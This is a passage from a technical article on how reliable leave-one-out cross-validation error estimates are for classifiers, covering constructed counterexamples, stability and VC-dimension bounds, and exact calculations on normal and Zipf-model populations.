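Because an error rate is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that one averaging 1.5% can reach 50% in at most 3% of cases. In the example, it does so in 2.4% of cases. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that for most classifier families of practical interest, including linear classifiers with two or more features, some valid version of the algorithm does no better than the limit from Markov's inequality, up to a constant factor.

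The flaw lies in the particular choices, and the version that always predicts 0 is better here. But the same leave-one-out proof shows that both versions have a low mean error rate. The proof limits how many of $N+1$ objects can fail but not how the failures cluster, and this version concentrates them in a few samples where its error rate is high.

### Predicting the rarer label

The examples so far use no labels to build the classifier, apart from the memory. But leave-one-out can also go wrong because of the labels alone. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether each object is labeled positive or negative, regardless of its features. Every classifier then has a true error rate of one half.

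Blum and colleagues describe a rule, which they credit to Kearns and Ron, that predicts "positive" for every new object if the sample contains an even number of positive objects, and "negative" if the number is odd. Suppose the number is odd. Leaving out a positive object makes it even, so the refitted rule correctly predicts "positive". Leaving out a negative object keeps it odd, so the refitted rule correctly predicts "negative". The leave-one-out estimate is 0% for every sample with an odd number of positive objects, which is half of them, and 100% for the rest.

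Classifying patients by whether a count is odd is unrealistic. A more plausible rule gives every new object the label that is rarer in the sample, as a gambler might bet on red because black has come up more often. If one positive object is left out of a sample with ten positive and ten negative objects, nine positive and ten negative ones remain, so the refitted rule correctly predicts "positive". It is also correct for each of the other 19 objects, so the leave-one-out estimate is 0.

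The probability that 20 coin tosses come out exactly balanced is

$$\binom{20}{10} \Big/ 2^{20} = 0.176,$$

so more than one sample in six has a zero estimate. With 100 observations, the probability is 0.080. It falls roughly as $0.8/\sqrt{N}$, which means that the sample must be four times as large to halve it. For comparison, the probability of no errors in 100 independent tests is about one in $10^{30}$.

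The estimate's average over all samples is again exactly right. In an unbalanced sample of even size, leaving out one object doesn't change which label is rarer. The refits are therefore wrong about all objects with the more common label and right about the others. With 11 positive and 9 negative objects, for example, the estimate is 55%. Unbalanced samples of 20 give an average estimate of about 61%, which offsets the zeros from the balanced ones.

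The cause is a tiny shift in the class proportions. Leaving out a positive object slightly lowers the share of positive objects among the rest, and leaving out a negative one slightly raises it. As *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) points out, the average training label therefore has a correlation of exactly $-1$ with the left-out label, so one can infer the left-out label from the training set.

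This matters even more when a classifier is judged by how it ranks objects. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose every new object gets the score $-p$, where $p$ is the share of positive objects in the training set. This score carries no information about the object's class, so its true area is 0.5. If $K$ of the $N$ objects are positive, a left-out positive object gets the score $-(K-1)/(N-1)$ and a left-out negative one gets $-K/(N-1)$. In any sample that contains both classes, every positive object therefore ranks above every negative one, and the leave-one-out area is 1.

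Leaving out a few more objects at a time weakens the effect but does not remove it. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* simulated leaving out four at a time from 250 to 300 randomly labelled objects. The same score still reached an average area of 0.76 when the classes were balanced, and 0.88 when one class made up only 10% of the objects.

### Do ordinary procedures behave like this?

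According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, Luntz and Brailovsky gave an example in which the true error rate varied widely even though the leave-one-out error was small. Vapnik and Chervonenkis then asked in 1974 whether, for most classification procedures of practical interest, a small leave-one-out error implies a small true error rate with high probability.

Kearns and Ron suspected that natural procedures behave better than the sum rule, and they identified a property that it lacks. Normally, removing an object from the sample should not improve the prediction for that object. But the classifier that the sum rule fits to 3, 8, 6 and 9 mislabels 6 and 8, while the refit without 6 labels 6 correctly and the refit without 8 labels 8 correctly. The odd-even count and the rarer-label rule lack the property too. Kearns and Ron proved that any procedure has the property if it picks the classifier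 with the lowest training error from a fixed family.

Kearns and Ron also gave an informal argument for gradient descent, which adjusts a classifier's parameters in small steps that each reduce the training error. Each object contributes to a step by moving the parameters in a direction that reduces the error on that object, so leaving the object out should make the prediction for it worse. They admitted that the argument strictly holds for only one step, since later steps start from different parameters when the object is left out, and they left the general case as an open problem.

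The property ensures that the leave-one-out estimate is never below the training error. This protects against the plain sum rule, whose training error would show that something is wrong. It does not help against the version with a memory or the version of the one-inclusion graph algorithm that adds up to multiples of 41, because neither has any training error. Many common classifiers, including one-nearest-neighbour, also fit their samples perfectly, so the property rules out nothing for them.

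A direct calculation is more informative for one-nearest-neighbour. Suppose again that a fair coin decides every label, and that no two distances between objects are equal. The estimate is 0 only if every object has the same label as its nearest neighbour. Link each object to its nearest neighbour, and the sample falls into groups of at least two objects, so there are at most $N/2$ groups. All the labels within a group must agree. The first label in each group is free and every further one has to match it, which happens with probability one half each time. There are at least $N/2$ such further labels, and the probability of a zero estimate is therefore at most

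$$2^{-N/2}.$$

For 20 objects this is about one in a thousand, compared with one in two for the sum rule and one in six for the rarer-label rule. The probability of no errors in 20 independent tests would be one in a million. So on coin-toss labels, a zero estimate for one-nearest-neighbour is no more likely than no errors in $N/2$ independent tests. The dependence between the refits makes a zero estimate more likely than it would be with $N$ independent tests, but the effect is far smaller than in the constructed examples. The calculation covers only labels unrelated to the features, and a real problem may lie between these extremes.

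Nachum and colleagues proved that, for a simple majority vote on coin-toss labels, the average squared error of the leave-one-out estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, while that of an estimate from an independent test set shrinks as $1/N$.

The constructed procedures are therefore weak evidence of how often a zero estimate misleads in practice, because nobody uses them and an ordinary procedure can behave much better. They do show that several arguments for trusting a zero estimate are invalid. Near-unbiasedness is not enough, since the estimate for the sum rule has no bias at all and can still mislead. A larger sample does not help without some knowledge of the procedure, and neither does a training error of 0. Even when the mean error rate is proven to be low, a few samples can still produce a zero estimate and a classifier with a very high error rate. Any upper limit on the error rate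 below 95% requires an assumption about the procedure or the population, and anyone who quotes such a limit should be able to name that assumption.

People disagree about how much this should worry practitioners. The blog post *Clever Methods of Overfitting* lists leave-one-out among the "brittle" measures of performance. Its author wrote in the comments that he could not trust leave-one-out results "because I know how to break it", and that he had seen people use it with feature selection and quickly overfit badly. One reader blamed the repeated use of the same data to compare sets of features, which would spoil an independent test set too, and thought leave-one-out was still the best of the imperfect options for a small data set. The author agreed that the repeated use was to blame, but replied that leave-one-out makes the problem worse, because large deviations from the average are easier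 to get with it than with a separate test set.

The sum rule shows how large this difference can be. Suppose an analyst has 20 observations from a very large population and numbers the population in ten different random orders. She computes the leave-one-out estimate of the sum rule for each numbering and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. Each numbering gives a zero estimate with probability about one half, so at least one of the ten does so in about 99.9% of samples. If she instead tested the ten classifiers on 20 new objects, the chance that any of them would make no errors would be about one in 100,000. She would probably learn that all ten classifiers are useless only from the separate test.

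## Bounds on the gap between the estimate and the true error rate

The leave-one-out estimate is misleading for the sum rule because removing one observation changes which half of the population the classifier gets wrong. Any useful limit on the gap between the estimate and the true error rate has to exclude this behaviour. Theorists mainly do this by assuming either that the procedure is stable, meaning that its output changes little when one observation is removed, or that it chooses from a limited class of classifiers.

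### Procedures whose classifier barely changes

The stricter form of stability concerns the classifier itself. Compare $A(S)$ with a refit that lacks one observation, and call the probability that they label a new object differently their distance. In the version of Kearns and Ron, a procedure has hypothesis stability $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ if this distance reaches $\beta_2$ in at most a share $\beta_1$ of all samples. For any such symmetric procedure, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$

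$$|\mathrm{LOO} - R(A(S))| \le \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{2N} + 3(\beta_1+\beta_2)}{\delta}}.$$

The theorem goes back to Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, who bounded the mean squared gap:

$$E\big[(\mathrm{LOO} - R(A(S)))^2\big] \le \frac{1}{2N} + 3c,$$

where $c$ is the probability that removing one observation changes the label of a new object. The square expands into averages of products, such as the product of the errors on two left-out objects or on two new objects. One can turn any of these products into another by adding or removing one training observation at a time, and a step matters only if it changes a prediction. Six steps are enough, and they pair off into three terms of size at most $c$. Hypothesis stability keeps $c$ below $\beta_1+\beta_2$. Markov's inequality then turns the average into a statement about most samples.

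Take $N = 1000$ and let both stability parameters be 0.001, so that in 99.9% of samples the loss of one observation changes the label of fewer than one new object in a thousand. At 95% confidence the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0005 + 0.006}{0.05}} = \sqrt{0.13} = 0.36.$$

After a zero estimate, the true error rate may still be as high as 36%. Even if the procedure were perfectly stable and always returned the same classifier, the bound would be 10%, whereas 1,000 correct results for a fixed classifier give an upper limit of 0.3%. The bound is this loose because Markov's inequality is crude and because the theorem covers estimates of every size, without using the fact that this one is zero.

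The 95% is also a share of all samples, not of the samples with a zero estimate. If a procedure gives a zero estimate in one sample out of twenty, the classifiers trained on those samples could all have true error rates above 36% without contradicting the theorem.

Nearest-neighbour rules are the main case where one can prove stability for every population. Rogers and Wagner's *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* (1978) gave the first bound of this kind for local rules, which label an object using only its $k$ nearest observations. Removing an observation can change the label only if it is among those $k$, which has probability $k/N$. For one-nearest-neighbour, $c$ is therefore at most $1/N$, and the mean squared gap is at most $3.5/N$, however many features there are. At $N = 100$, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.19.

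| Observations $N$ | 95% limit for one-nearest-neighbour after a zero estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8.4% |

When a nearest-neighbour rule uses several neighbours, removing one often leaves the vote unchanged. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, used this to bound the mean squared gap for two classes by $(1 + 24\sqrt{k/2\pi})/N$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $N$ the number of observations. For three neighbours and 100 observations, the root-mean-square gap is then at most 0.419. Dougherty, Zollanvari and Braga-Neto (2011), in *The Illusion of Distribution-Free Small-Sample Classification in Genomics*, give 0.353 for the same case, but that figure does not follow from the theorem. The lemma that Devroye and Wagner published a few months later has smaller constants and lowers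 the bound from 0.419 to about 0.30.

The earlier of the two 1979 papers also contains a bound on the probability of a large gap. This bound falls exponentially with $N$, but its constants are poor. For one-nearest-neighbour with a single feature, it needs about 2.1 million observations to guarantee a gap below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, while the mean squared bound with Markov's inequality needs 7,000. The exponential bound needs fewer observations only when the allowed failure probability is below roughly one in 14,000. It also gets worse with more features, because more objects can then share the same nearest neighbour. Devroye and Wagner did not know whether this dependence was necessary.

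### Procedures that choose from a limited class

Hypothesis stability is difficult to prove for the many procedures that choose the classifier with the lowest training error from a class. Kearns and Ron explain why. Suppose one classifier in the class mislabels 20% of the population and another mislabels a different 20.1%. A single observation may decide which of them fits the sample better, and so change the chosen classifier's labels on about 40% of all objects while hardly changing its true error rate.

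Kearns and Ron therefore introduced error stability, which requires only that removing one example changes the true error rate by $\beta_2$ or more in at most a share $\beta_1$ of samples. The sum rule satisfies this with both parameters equal to 0, so error stability alone cannot be enough to bound the gap. Kearns and Ron also require that the class has a limited VC dimension $d$ and that the leave-one-out estimate rarely falls below the training error.

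In a limited class, the training error is unlikely to be far below the true error rate, so an estimate at least as high as the training error is also unlikely to be far below it. On average, the estimate equals the refits' true error rate, which is close to the true error rate of $A(S)$ because of error stability. Since the estimate is almost never much too low, it cannot often be much too high, or its average would be too high as well.

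Procedures that minimise the training error meet both stability conditions automatically. Their true error rate is close to the best in the class with $N$ observations and with $N-1$, and leaving out an object never repairs the prediction for it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for them is at most

$$\frac{8}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\big(\ln(9N/d)+2\big)}{N}}.$$

For straight-line boundaries between two classes on two features, $d$ is 3. At 95% confidence, this bound falls below 100% only with about 1.8 million observations. Kearns and Ron call the bound a sanity check because it shows that, in the worst case, the leave-one-out estimate is not much worse than the training error. They proved a similar result for procedures that pick a classifier at random, where a classifier's probability of being picked falls exponentially with its number of training errors.

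A zero estimate needs only the half of the argument about estimates that are too low, and there the mathematics is far kinder. For a procedure that minimises the training error, a zero estimate implies a training error of 0. So one can ask how likely it is that any bad classifier in the class fits the whole sample. A classifier with a true error rate above $p$ does so with probability at most $(1-p)^N$. With $M$ candidates, the probability that at least one of the bad ones does is at most

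$$M(1-p)^N \le M e^{-pN}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the 95% limit

$$p = \frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{N}.$$

The limit is above 0 for any number of observations. For 1,000 candidates and 100 observations, it is $(6.9 + 3.0)/100$, or about 9.9%. With a single candidate, the formula reduces to the $3/N$ of an independent test set, so searching among 1,000 candidates roughly triples the limit.

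This calculation uses the leave-one-out estimate only to guarantee that the training error is 0, which the analyst can check directly. The same limit holds for any procedure, stable or not, that returns a classifier from the class with a training error of 0. The limit is valid only if every candidate is counted. If researchers look for one gene among 20,000 and try ten cut-offs for each, there are 200,000 candidates, and with 40 patients the limit is 38%.

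Most classes in use are infinite, and the VC dimension then takes the place of the count. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote a bound by Blumer and co-workers for the case in which some member of the class is always right. The probability that a classifier with no training errors has a true error rate of at least $p$ is at most

$$2\left(\frac{2eN}{d}\right)^{d} 2^{-Np/2}.$$

The proof does not depend on the assumption that the class contains a perfect classifier, because it concerns only classifiers that fit the sample perfectly. With $d = 3$, the 95% limit on the true error rate is 56% for 100 observations and 7.6% for 1,000.

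### Is a small estimate worthless without assumptions about the population?

Dougherty and colleagues think so, at least for the small samples of genomics. Their main example is the histogram rule, which divides the possible feature values into fixed cells and gives each new object the most common label in its cell. They quote a bound on the root-mean-square error of leave-one-out that holds for every population and any number of cells:

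$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 6/e}{N} + \frac{6}{\sqrt{\pi(N-1)}}}.$$

At $N = 100$ the formula gives 0.610 (the paper prints 0.601), and at $N = 10{,}000$ it still gives 0.185. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that with 100 observations "even a very small estimate is of no value".

The bound covers deviations in both directions, and a loose bound does not show that the estimate is bad. The histogram rule also minimises the training error over all ways of labelling its cells. Four cells can be labelled in only 16 ways, so a zero estimate from 100 observations limits the true error rate to 5.8% at 95% confidence, for any population. With 16 cells the limit is 14%.

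Their pessimism is more justified for the way genomic studies usually proceed. Sixteen cells correspond to four genes, each either active or inactive. If the procedure also chooses these four from 20,000 genes, there are about $7 \times 10^{15}$ possible sets, each with 65,536 possible labellings. The limit then rises to about 50%, the error rate of tossing a coin.

### The majority rule

A histogram rule with a single cell gives every new object the label that is more common in the sample. Nachum and colleagues propose this majority rule as a benchmark that any theory of cross-validation should explain. When a fair coin decides the labels, the rule's true error rate is always one half, so all of the estimate's error comes from the leave-one-out tests.

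Suppose there are 100 observations. If exactly 50 are positive, leaving out a positive object puts the negative ones in the majority, and leaving out a negative object does the reverse. Every refit is wrong about its left-out object, and the estimate is 100%. This happens in 8.0% of samples. In all other samples, removing one object does not change the majority's label, so the estimate equals the share of the rarer label, which is also the training error. The mean squared error is therefore

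$$0.0796 \times 0.5^2 + \frac{1}{4 \times 100} = 0.0224,$$

and the root-mean-square error is 0.15. For 100 independent tests, it is 0.05. Almost nine tenths of the mean squared error comes from the balanced samples.

On a balanced sample, the majority rule's leave-one-out estimate is too high, so this error does not mislead an analyst who has found no errors. The majority rule gives a zero estimate only if all 100 labels are the same, which has probability $2^{-99}$ for coin tosses. The rarer-label rule is also unstable at a balanced sample, but its estimate there is zero even though its true error rate is 1/2.

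Nachum and colleagues also calculated what happens if one leaves out larger groups, or folds. Their exact formula gives these root-mean-square errors for the majority rule with 100 coin-toss labels:

| Method of testing | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 100 independent test objects | 0.050 |
| 2 folds of 50 | 0.064 |
| 10 folds of 10 | 0.078 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.150 |

For large samples, the mean squared error with $k$ folds grows like $\sqrt{k}/N$. Bounds based on hypothesis stability instead predict that the error falls as $k$ increases. Removing half of the sample changes the majority class far more often than removing one observation, so by that measure the majority rule is least stable with two folds, even though that choice gives the smallest mean squared error.

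The result extends beyond the majority rule to any procedure that minimises the training error over a class with at least two different classifiers. Two classifiers in such a class disagree on some object. If the population consists only of this object, with labels decided by a coin, the procedure must predict the majority label in its training set. The mean squared error of $k$-fold cross-validation on this population is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{k}/N$. For leave-one-out, where $k = N$, this is the same slow rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ as for the majority rule itself. Even with the best number of folds, the mean squared error on this population is about 1.64 times that of $N$ independent tests.

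This result describes the typical size of the estimate's error for the worst population and does not specifically address zero estimates. It rules out a general theorem that treats the $N$ left-out objects as independent tests, but a particular population can be much more favourable.

### Instability and correlation

Fewer folds are not always better. In their 2025 paper, Nachum and colleagues split the mean squared error into parts that explain why. For leave-one-out, the decomposition is

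$$E\big[(\mathrm{LOO}-R(A(S)))^2\big] = E\big[(\bar R - R(A(S)))^2\big] + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_1, e_2) + \frac{v}{N} + C.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average true error rate of the $N$ refits, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors on two left-out objects, and $v$ is the average variance of a single test. The correction $C$ is zero if the procedure's true error rate is the same for every sample.

If the tests were independent and the classifier never changed, only the $v/N$ term would remain. For the sum rule, the refits have exactly the same error rate as the full classifier, so the instability term $E[(\bar R - R(A(S)))^2]$ is 0. But all the tests give the same result, so the covariance is 0.25, the largest value possible, and the root-mean-square error is 0.5. The majority rule has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a covariance of 0.02 at $N = 100$.

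For the procedure that guesses the weights of a sum from its remainders, the instability term dominates instead. With ten weights and ten observations, its refits are far worse than the full classifier. Leaving out larger groups makes the estimate worse as soon as $N$ exceeds ten. Nachum and colleagues conclude that no number of folds is best for all procedures.

They also constructed a rule for which $k$-fold cross-validation is no more accurate, up to a constant factor, than testing on a single fold. The rule gives every object the same label and switches that label each time the number of positive objects in the training set passes another multiple of $\sqrt{N/k}$. So in general, almost nothing stronger can be guaranteed than Blum and colleagues' result that cross-validation is at least as good as testing on one fold.

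### Must an accurate estimate come from a stable procedure?

Kearns and Ron claimed in their Theorem 5.3 that a procedure without error stability has an inaccurate leave-one-out estimate with a certain probability. Their argument starts from the fact that the average gap between the estimate and the true error rate equals the average change in the true error rate when one observation is removed. If the true error rate changes by at least $\beta_2$ in a share $\beta_1$ of samples, then it changes in the same direction in at least half of these. Kearns and Ron inferred that the average gap is at least $\beta_1\beta_2/2$, but they overlooked that changes in the opposite direction can cancel these changes in the average.

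Nachum and colleagues found the mistake and gave a counterexample. Objects are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with label 1 if they are above one half. Let $q$ be the share of positive objects in the sample. Given the full sample, the procedure predicts 1 between $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{q}{2}$ and $1 - \frac{q}{2}$, and 0 elsewhere. It mislabels two intervals of length $q/2$, one just below one half and one at the upper end, so its true error rate is $q$. Given one observation fewer, it predicts 0 for everything. Each refit therefore mislabels the object left out exactly when that object is positive, so the leave-one-out estimate is also $q$.

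The estimate equals the full classifier's true error rate in every sample, even though the leave-one-out refits have a true error rate of one half and the full classifier usually does not. With two observations, the true error rates of the refits and the full classifier differ by an average of 25 percentage points.

The correction affects only the claim that stability is necessary, so the upper limits above still hold. It also does not show that unstable procedures are safe, since its example is as artificial as the sum rule. Nachum and colleagues also proved that if a procedure's true error rate varies little from sample to sample, the instability term must be small for the estimate to be accurate.

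### Guarantees on average and guarantees for most samples

A learning procedure can have a low leave-one-out estimate by design. One such procedure is the one-inclusion rule of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, whose weakness appeared in the example with multiples of 41. It uses a graph whose vertices are all the labellings of $N$ objects that members of the family can produce. An edge joins two labellings if they differ on exactly one object. When one label is hidden and the rest are known, at most two labellings remain possible, and if two remain, an edge joins them. The rule gives each edge a direction and predicts the hidden label from the labelling the edge points to.

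If a given labelling is the true one, the rule makes one leave-one-out mistake for each edge that points away from that labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that one can direct the edges so that at most $d$ point away from any labelling, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The leave-one-out estimate is therefore at most $d/N$ on every realisable sample, meaning one that some member of the family labels correctly. By the identity, the mean error rate after $N-1$ observations is also at most $d/N$.

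The bound on the estimate holds for every sample, but the bound on the true error rate holds only on average over samples. With $d = 1$ and $N = 100$, the estimate and the mean true error rate are both at most 1%. By Markov's inequality, the true error rate then reaches 20% in at most 5% of samples. At 99.9% confidence, the inequality gives no limit below 100%. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that these limits cannot be improved much for some versions of the rule.

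Lowering the tolerated failure probability from 5% to 0.1% raises the limit for 1,000 candidates and 100 observations only from 9.9% to $(\ln 1000 + \ln 1000)/100$, or 13.8%, because the limit depends on the logarithm of that probability. This limit, which holds for most samples, is derived from the classifiers' fit to the data. Bounds derived from the average of the leave-one-out estimate, including those of Kearns and Ron, have to divide by the failure probability or its square root. Kearns and Ron used the majority rule's balanced samples, which become rarer only slowly as $N$ grows, to show that this cannot be avoided in general.

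Recent work has made the guarantees for the estimate itself very precise. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, consider $M$ experts who each predict a number for every object. The learner must predict a hidden response by adopting the prediction of one of the experts. For losses between 0 and $B$ that grow with the distance between prediction and response, they construct a rule whose leave-one-out loss, on every sample, exceeds the average loss $r$ of the best expert by at most a constant times

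$$\sqrt{\frac{B r \log M}{N}} + \frac{B \log M}{N}.$$

No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant in the proof is $2^{15}$, so with 1,000 experts, one of them perfect, the bound gives no information unless $N$ exceeds about 226,000. It describes how the loss shrinks as $N$ grows, but it is of no use for a sample of 100 patients.

The bound also limits the leave-one-out loss of a specially built rule, not the true error rate of a classifier that happened to produce a zero estimate. Relating the two still requires the identity, which gives an average. Other constructions can support stronger conclusions. Gao and Qian report that Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy used an inequality of this kind to derive an optimal PAC bound, a guarantee that holds for most samples.

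### Can an analyst check stability from the data?

The stability bound $k/N$ for nearest-neighbour rules follows from counting, so it needs no empirical check. No such calculation is available for a procedure with feature selection and tuning, so an analyst might try to measure its stability instead.

An analyst can easily check stability at one sample by refitting the procedure without each observation in turn and counting how often the refits disagree with $A(S)$ on new objects, which need no labels. But the theorem requires stability across samples. In the example with multiples of 41, for most samples the refits never disagree with the full classifier, so the check does not reveal the rare bad samples.

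To check stability across samples, she needs more samples. By the $3/N$ rule, confirming the value $\beta_1 = 0.001$ from the start of this section would take about 3,000 independent samples of 1,000 observations each, none of them unstable. With those three million observations she would get an upper limit of 36% on the error rate, whereas an independent test set of 1,000 observations without errors would give her a limit of 0.3%.

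Splitting the data this way is clumsy, but it can't be improved much. Kim and Barber proved in 2023 that if we can run a procedure but not analyse it, and assume nothing about the population, no valid test of stability has much more power than the number of separate samples available allows. Luo and Barber found a similar limit in 2024 for tests of a procedure's mean error rate. Such tests are nearly uninformative unless the data set is many times larger than the sample size in question. Assuming stability helps only when the stability is so strong that the fitted classifier is practically fixed.

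Estimating the variance of the leave-one-out estimate does not solve the problem. The usual standard error is computed from the spread of the $N$ results, and after a zero estimate there is no spread, so the standard error is 0. It is also 0 for the sum rule, although that rule's estimate varies between samples as much as an estimate can. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimator of the variance of $k$-fold cross-validation exists. The covariance between folds cannot be determined from one sample, and it accounts for nearly all of the error for the sum and majority rules. Nachum and colleagues report that Bayle and co-workers obtained valid large-sample confidence intervals in 2020, but only under an additional condition on how the procedure's loss depends on the data, which an analyst would again have to justify by studying the procedure.

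## Exact calculations and simulations on known populations

A statistician who specifies the population can measure the error in a leave-one-out estimate, which an analyst with only one sample cannot do. She draws a sample, fits a classifier, calculates its true error rate from the population and compares that with the leave-one-out estimate. Repeating this thousands of times, or calculating the probabilities exactly, shows how ordinary procedures behave between the extremes of the constructed counterexamples. The results hold only for the populations studied.

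### Two overlapping normal classes

In 1978 the statistician Ned Glick studied one of the simplest cases. Each object has one feature, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both classes, and the class means are a distance $m$ apart. Each sample contains ten objects from each class. The procedure is linear discriminant analysis, which here assigns a new object to the class with the nearer sample mean. No classifier can have an error rate below $\Phi(-m/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $m = 2$ this minimum is 15.9%.

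Glick drew 400 samples for each distance between the classes, and Dougherty and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20,000. The average leave-one-out estimate was slightly above the average true error rate, while the average training error was below even the error rate of the best possible classifier. The two estimates varied about equally from sample to sample when the classes were far apart, but the leave-one-out estimate varied much more when the classes overlapped. Glick wrote of leave-one-out for linear discriminants that "one should not use this modification of the counting estimator."

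The extra spread arises because leaving an object out of a class of ten moves that class's mean away from it. Its distance from that mean grows by a factor of 10/9, while its distance from the other class's mean stays the same. If the two sample means coincide, every left-out object is therefore nearer to the wrong mean, and the estimate is 100%, although the training error would be near 50%. Sample means are rarely close to each other at $m = 4$, but they often are when $m$ is small. The majority rule has the same weakness when the sample is balanced. In both cases the estimate is too high, so this kind of spread does not produce false zeros.

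### When the training error is more accurate

The histogram rule, which labels each cell of a table by majority vote, can be analyzed exactly because a sample is a set of counts. Braga-Neto's *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* (2009) reviews these calculations. Most of them use a Zipf model, in which the probability of the $i$-th cell is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ in one class and the other class has the same probabilities in reverse order. The two classes are equally common. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the classes in different cells and makes the problem easier.

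With 20 observations and a mean error rate of about 20%, the training error had the largest downward bias and the smallest spread, while the cross-validation estimates, including leave-one-out, were nearly unbiased but had the largest spread. With four cells, the training error had a smaller root-mean-square error than the cross-validation estimates and was as accurate as a bootstrap method that takes far more computation. Braga-Neto found that this held when there were fewer than 30 observations, few cells and a low to moderate error rate.

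Leave-one-out is more erratic than the training error because one observation can change its count by several errors. Suppose a cell contains three objects of class A and five of class B, and ties go to A. Both estimates count the three A objects as errors. If the cell had one fewer B object, the training error would still count three errors. But leaving out any of the four remaining B objects would create a tie, and that object would be classified as A, so leave-one-out would count seven errors.

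Dougherty and colleagues compared the two estimates for 20, 40 and 60 observations over the whole range of difficulty in the Zipf model:

| Cells | Estimate with the smaller root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 4 | training error |
| 8 | little difference |
| 16 | leave-one-out |

Whether leave-one-out is better than the training error also depends on the sample size. For a problem whose minimum error rate is 20%, leave-one-out was better with eight cells only below 35 observations. With 16 cells it was better at every size calculated, but the training error must eventually become better there too, because its downward bias disappears as the cells fill up. So near-unbiasedness alone does not justify choosing leave-one-out over the training error.

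Assuming a family of populations also makes the guarantees much stronger. For the training error with four cells, a bound that covers every population requires 1,667 observations to keep the root-mean-square error below 0.12, while 40 are enough within the Zipf model. The assumption that helps most is that the minimum error rate is low. Dougherty and colleagues found that the root-mean-square error of leave-one-out grows with the minimum error rate, both in the Zipf model and in models with 5, 10 or 25 normally distributed features. To be sure that the estimate is accurate, an analyst would therefore have to know beforehand that the classes are easy to separate, which is what she is trying to find out.

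### How correlation affects the spread

Until 2005, exact work on these estimators covered their averages and variances, according to Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*. It left out how the estimate and the true error rate vary together. That omission matters because both change from sample to sample. Write $\sigma_{est}$ and $\sigma_{true}$ for their standard deviations and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. The variance of the gap is

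$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{LOO} - R(A(S))) = \sigma_{est}^2 + \sigma_{true}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{est}\,\sigma_{true},$$

and the mean squared error is this variance plus the square of the bias.

Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the true error rate has a standard deviation of 5. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 5 points if they are perfectly correlated, 11.2 if they are uncorrelated, and 12.4 if their correlation is $-0.3$. Hanczar, Hua and Dougherty (2007), in *Decorrelation of the True and Estimated Classifier Errors in High-Dimensional Settings*, point out that the correlation stops mattering in large samples, where both standard deviations are close to zero.

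The correlation also determines how much an analyst can learn about her classifier from an unusually low estimate. The best straight-line prediction of the true error rate from the estimate has slope $\rho\,\sigma_{true}/\sigma_{est}$. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.3, the slope is 0.15. If the estimate and the true error rate both average 25%, a zero estimate lowers the predicted true error rate only to about 21%.

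A correlation of 0.3 between the estimated and true error rates is optimistic for small samples. Braga-Neto reports exact results for the Zipf model with minimum error rates of 10% and 40%, where the correlation was generally below 0.3. It tended to fall as the number of cells rose, and for small samples it was lower for leave-one-out than for the training error. With 20 observations and 32 cells, the leave-one-out correlation was negative, so samples with lower estimates tended to give worse classifiers.

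Empty cells are a likely explanation. With 20 observations in 32 cells, many objects are alone in their cell. The rule assigns empty cells to class A, so a lone object of class B is misclassified when it is left out. If two B objects share a cell, the one that remains keeps the cell labeled B, so neither counts as an error. Samples whose B objects are spread over many cells therefore give high estimates, but they also lead the classifier to label more cells correctly, which lowers its true error rate.

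Hanczar and colleagues simulated procedures closer to those of genomic studies. They drew samples of 50 or 100 objects with 200 or 400 features, selected a few of the features by one of three methods, and fitted several types of classifier. They measured each classifier's true error rate on a further 10,000 simulated objects, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times per setting. The correlation between the estimated and true error rates was typically close to zero when the features were selected from the data, and higher when a small set of features was fixed in advance. Feature selection is also known to increase the variance of cross-validation, but Hanczar and colleagues concluded that the loss of correlation did more to make the estimates inaccurate.

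### The true error rate after a zero estimate

In Glick's model, we can work out exactly what a zero estimate implies about the classifier. The classifier's cut-off lies midway between the two sample means, so its true error rate depends on their sum and on whether they are in the right order. The leave-one-out estimate depends on the difference between the sample means and on how the objects scatter around them. For normal samples, the means are independent of the scatter. With equal variances and class sizes, the sum of the two means is also independent of their difference. The estimate and the true error rate are therefore independent as long as the means are in the right order. The order is wrong in about one sample in 80 at $m = 1$, and practically never at $m = 2$.

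The theorem of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani on least-squares regression rests on the same kind of separation, and this is a counterpart for classification. It means that a zero estimate leaves the distribution of the true error rate exactly where it was. The estimate does change in probability with the distance between the classes, as numerical integration for ten objects per class shows:

| Distance $m$ | Minimum error rate | Chance of a zero estimate | True error rate after a zero estimate, 95% of cases |
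|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.05% | 30.9% to 32.5% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.7% | 15.9% to 18.1% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 6.7% to 8.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 60% | 2.3% to 3.3% |

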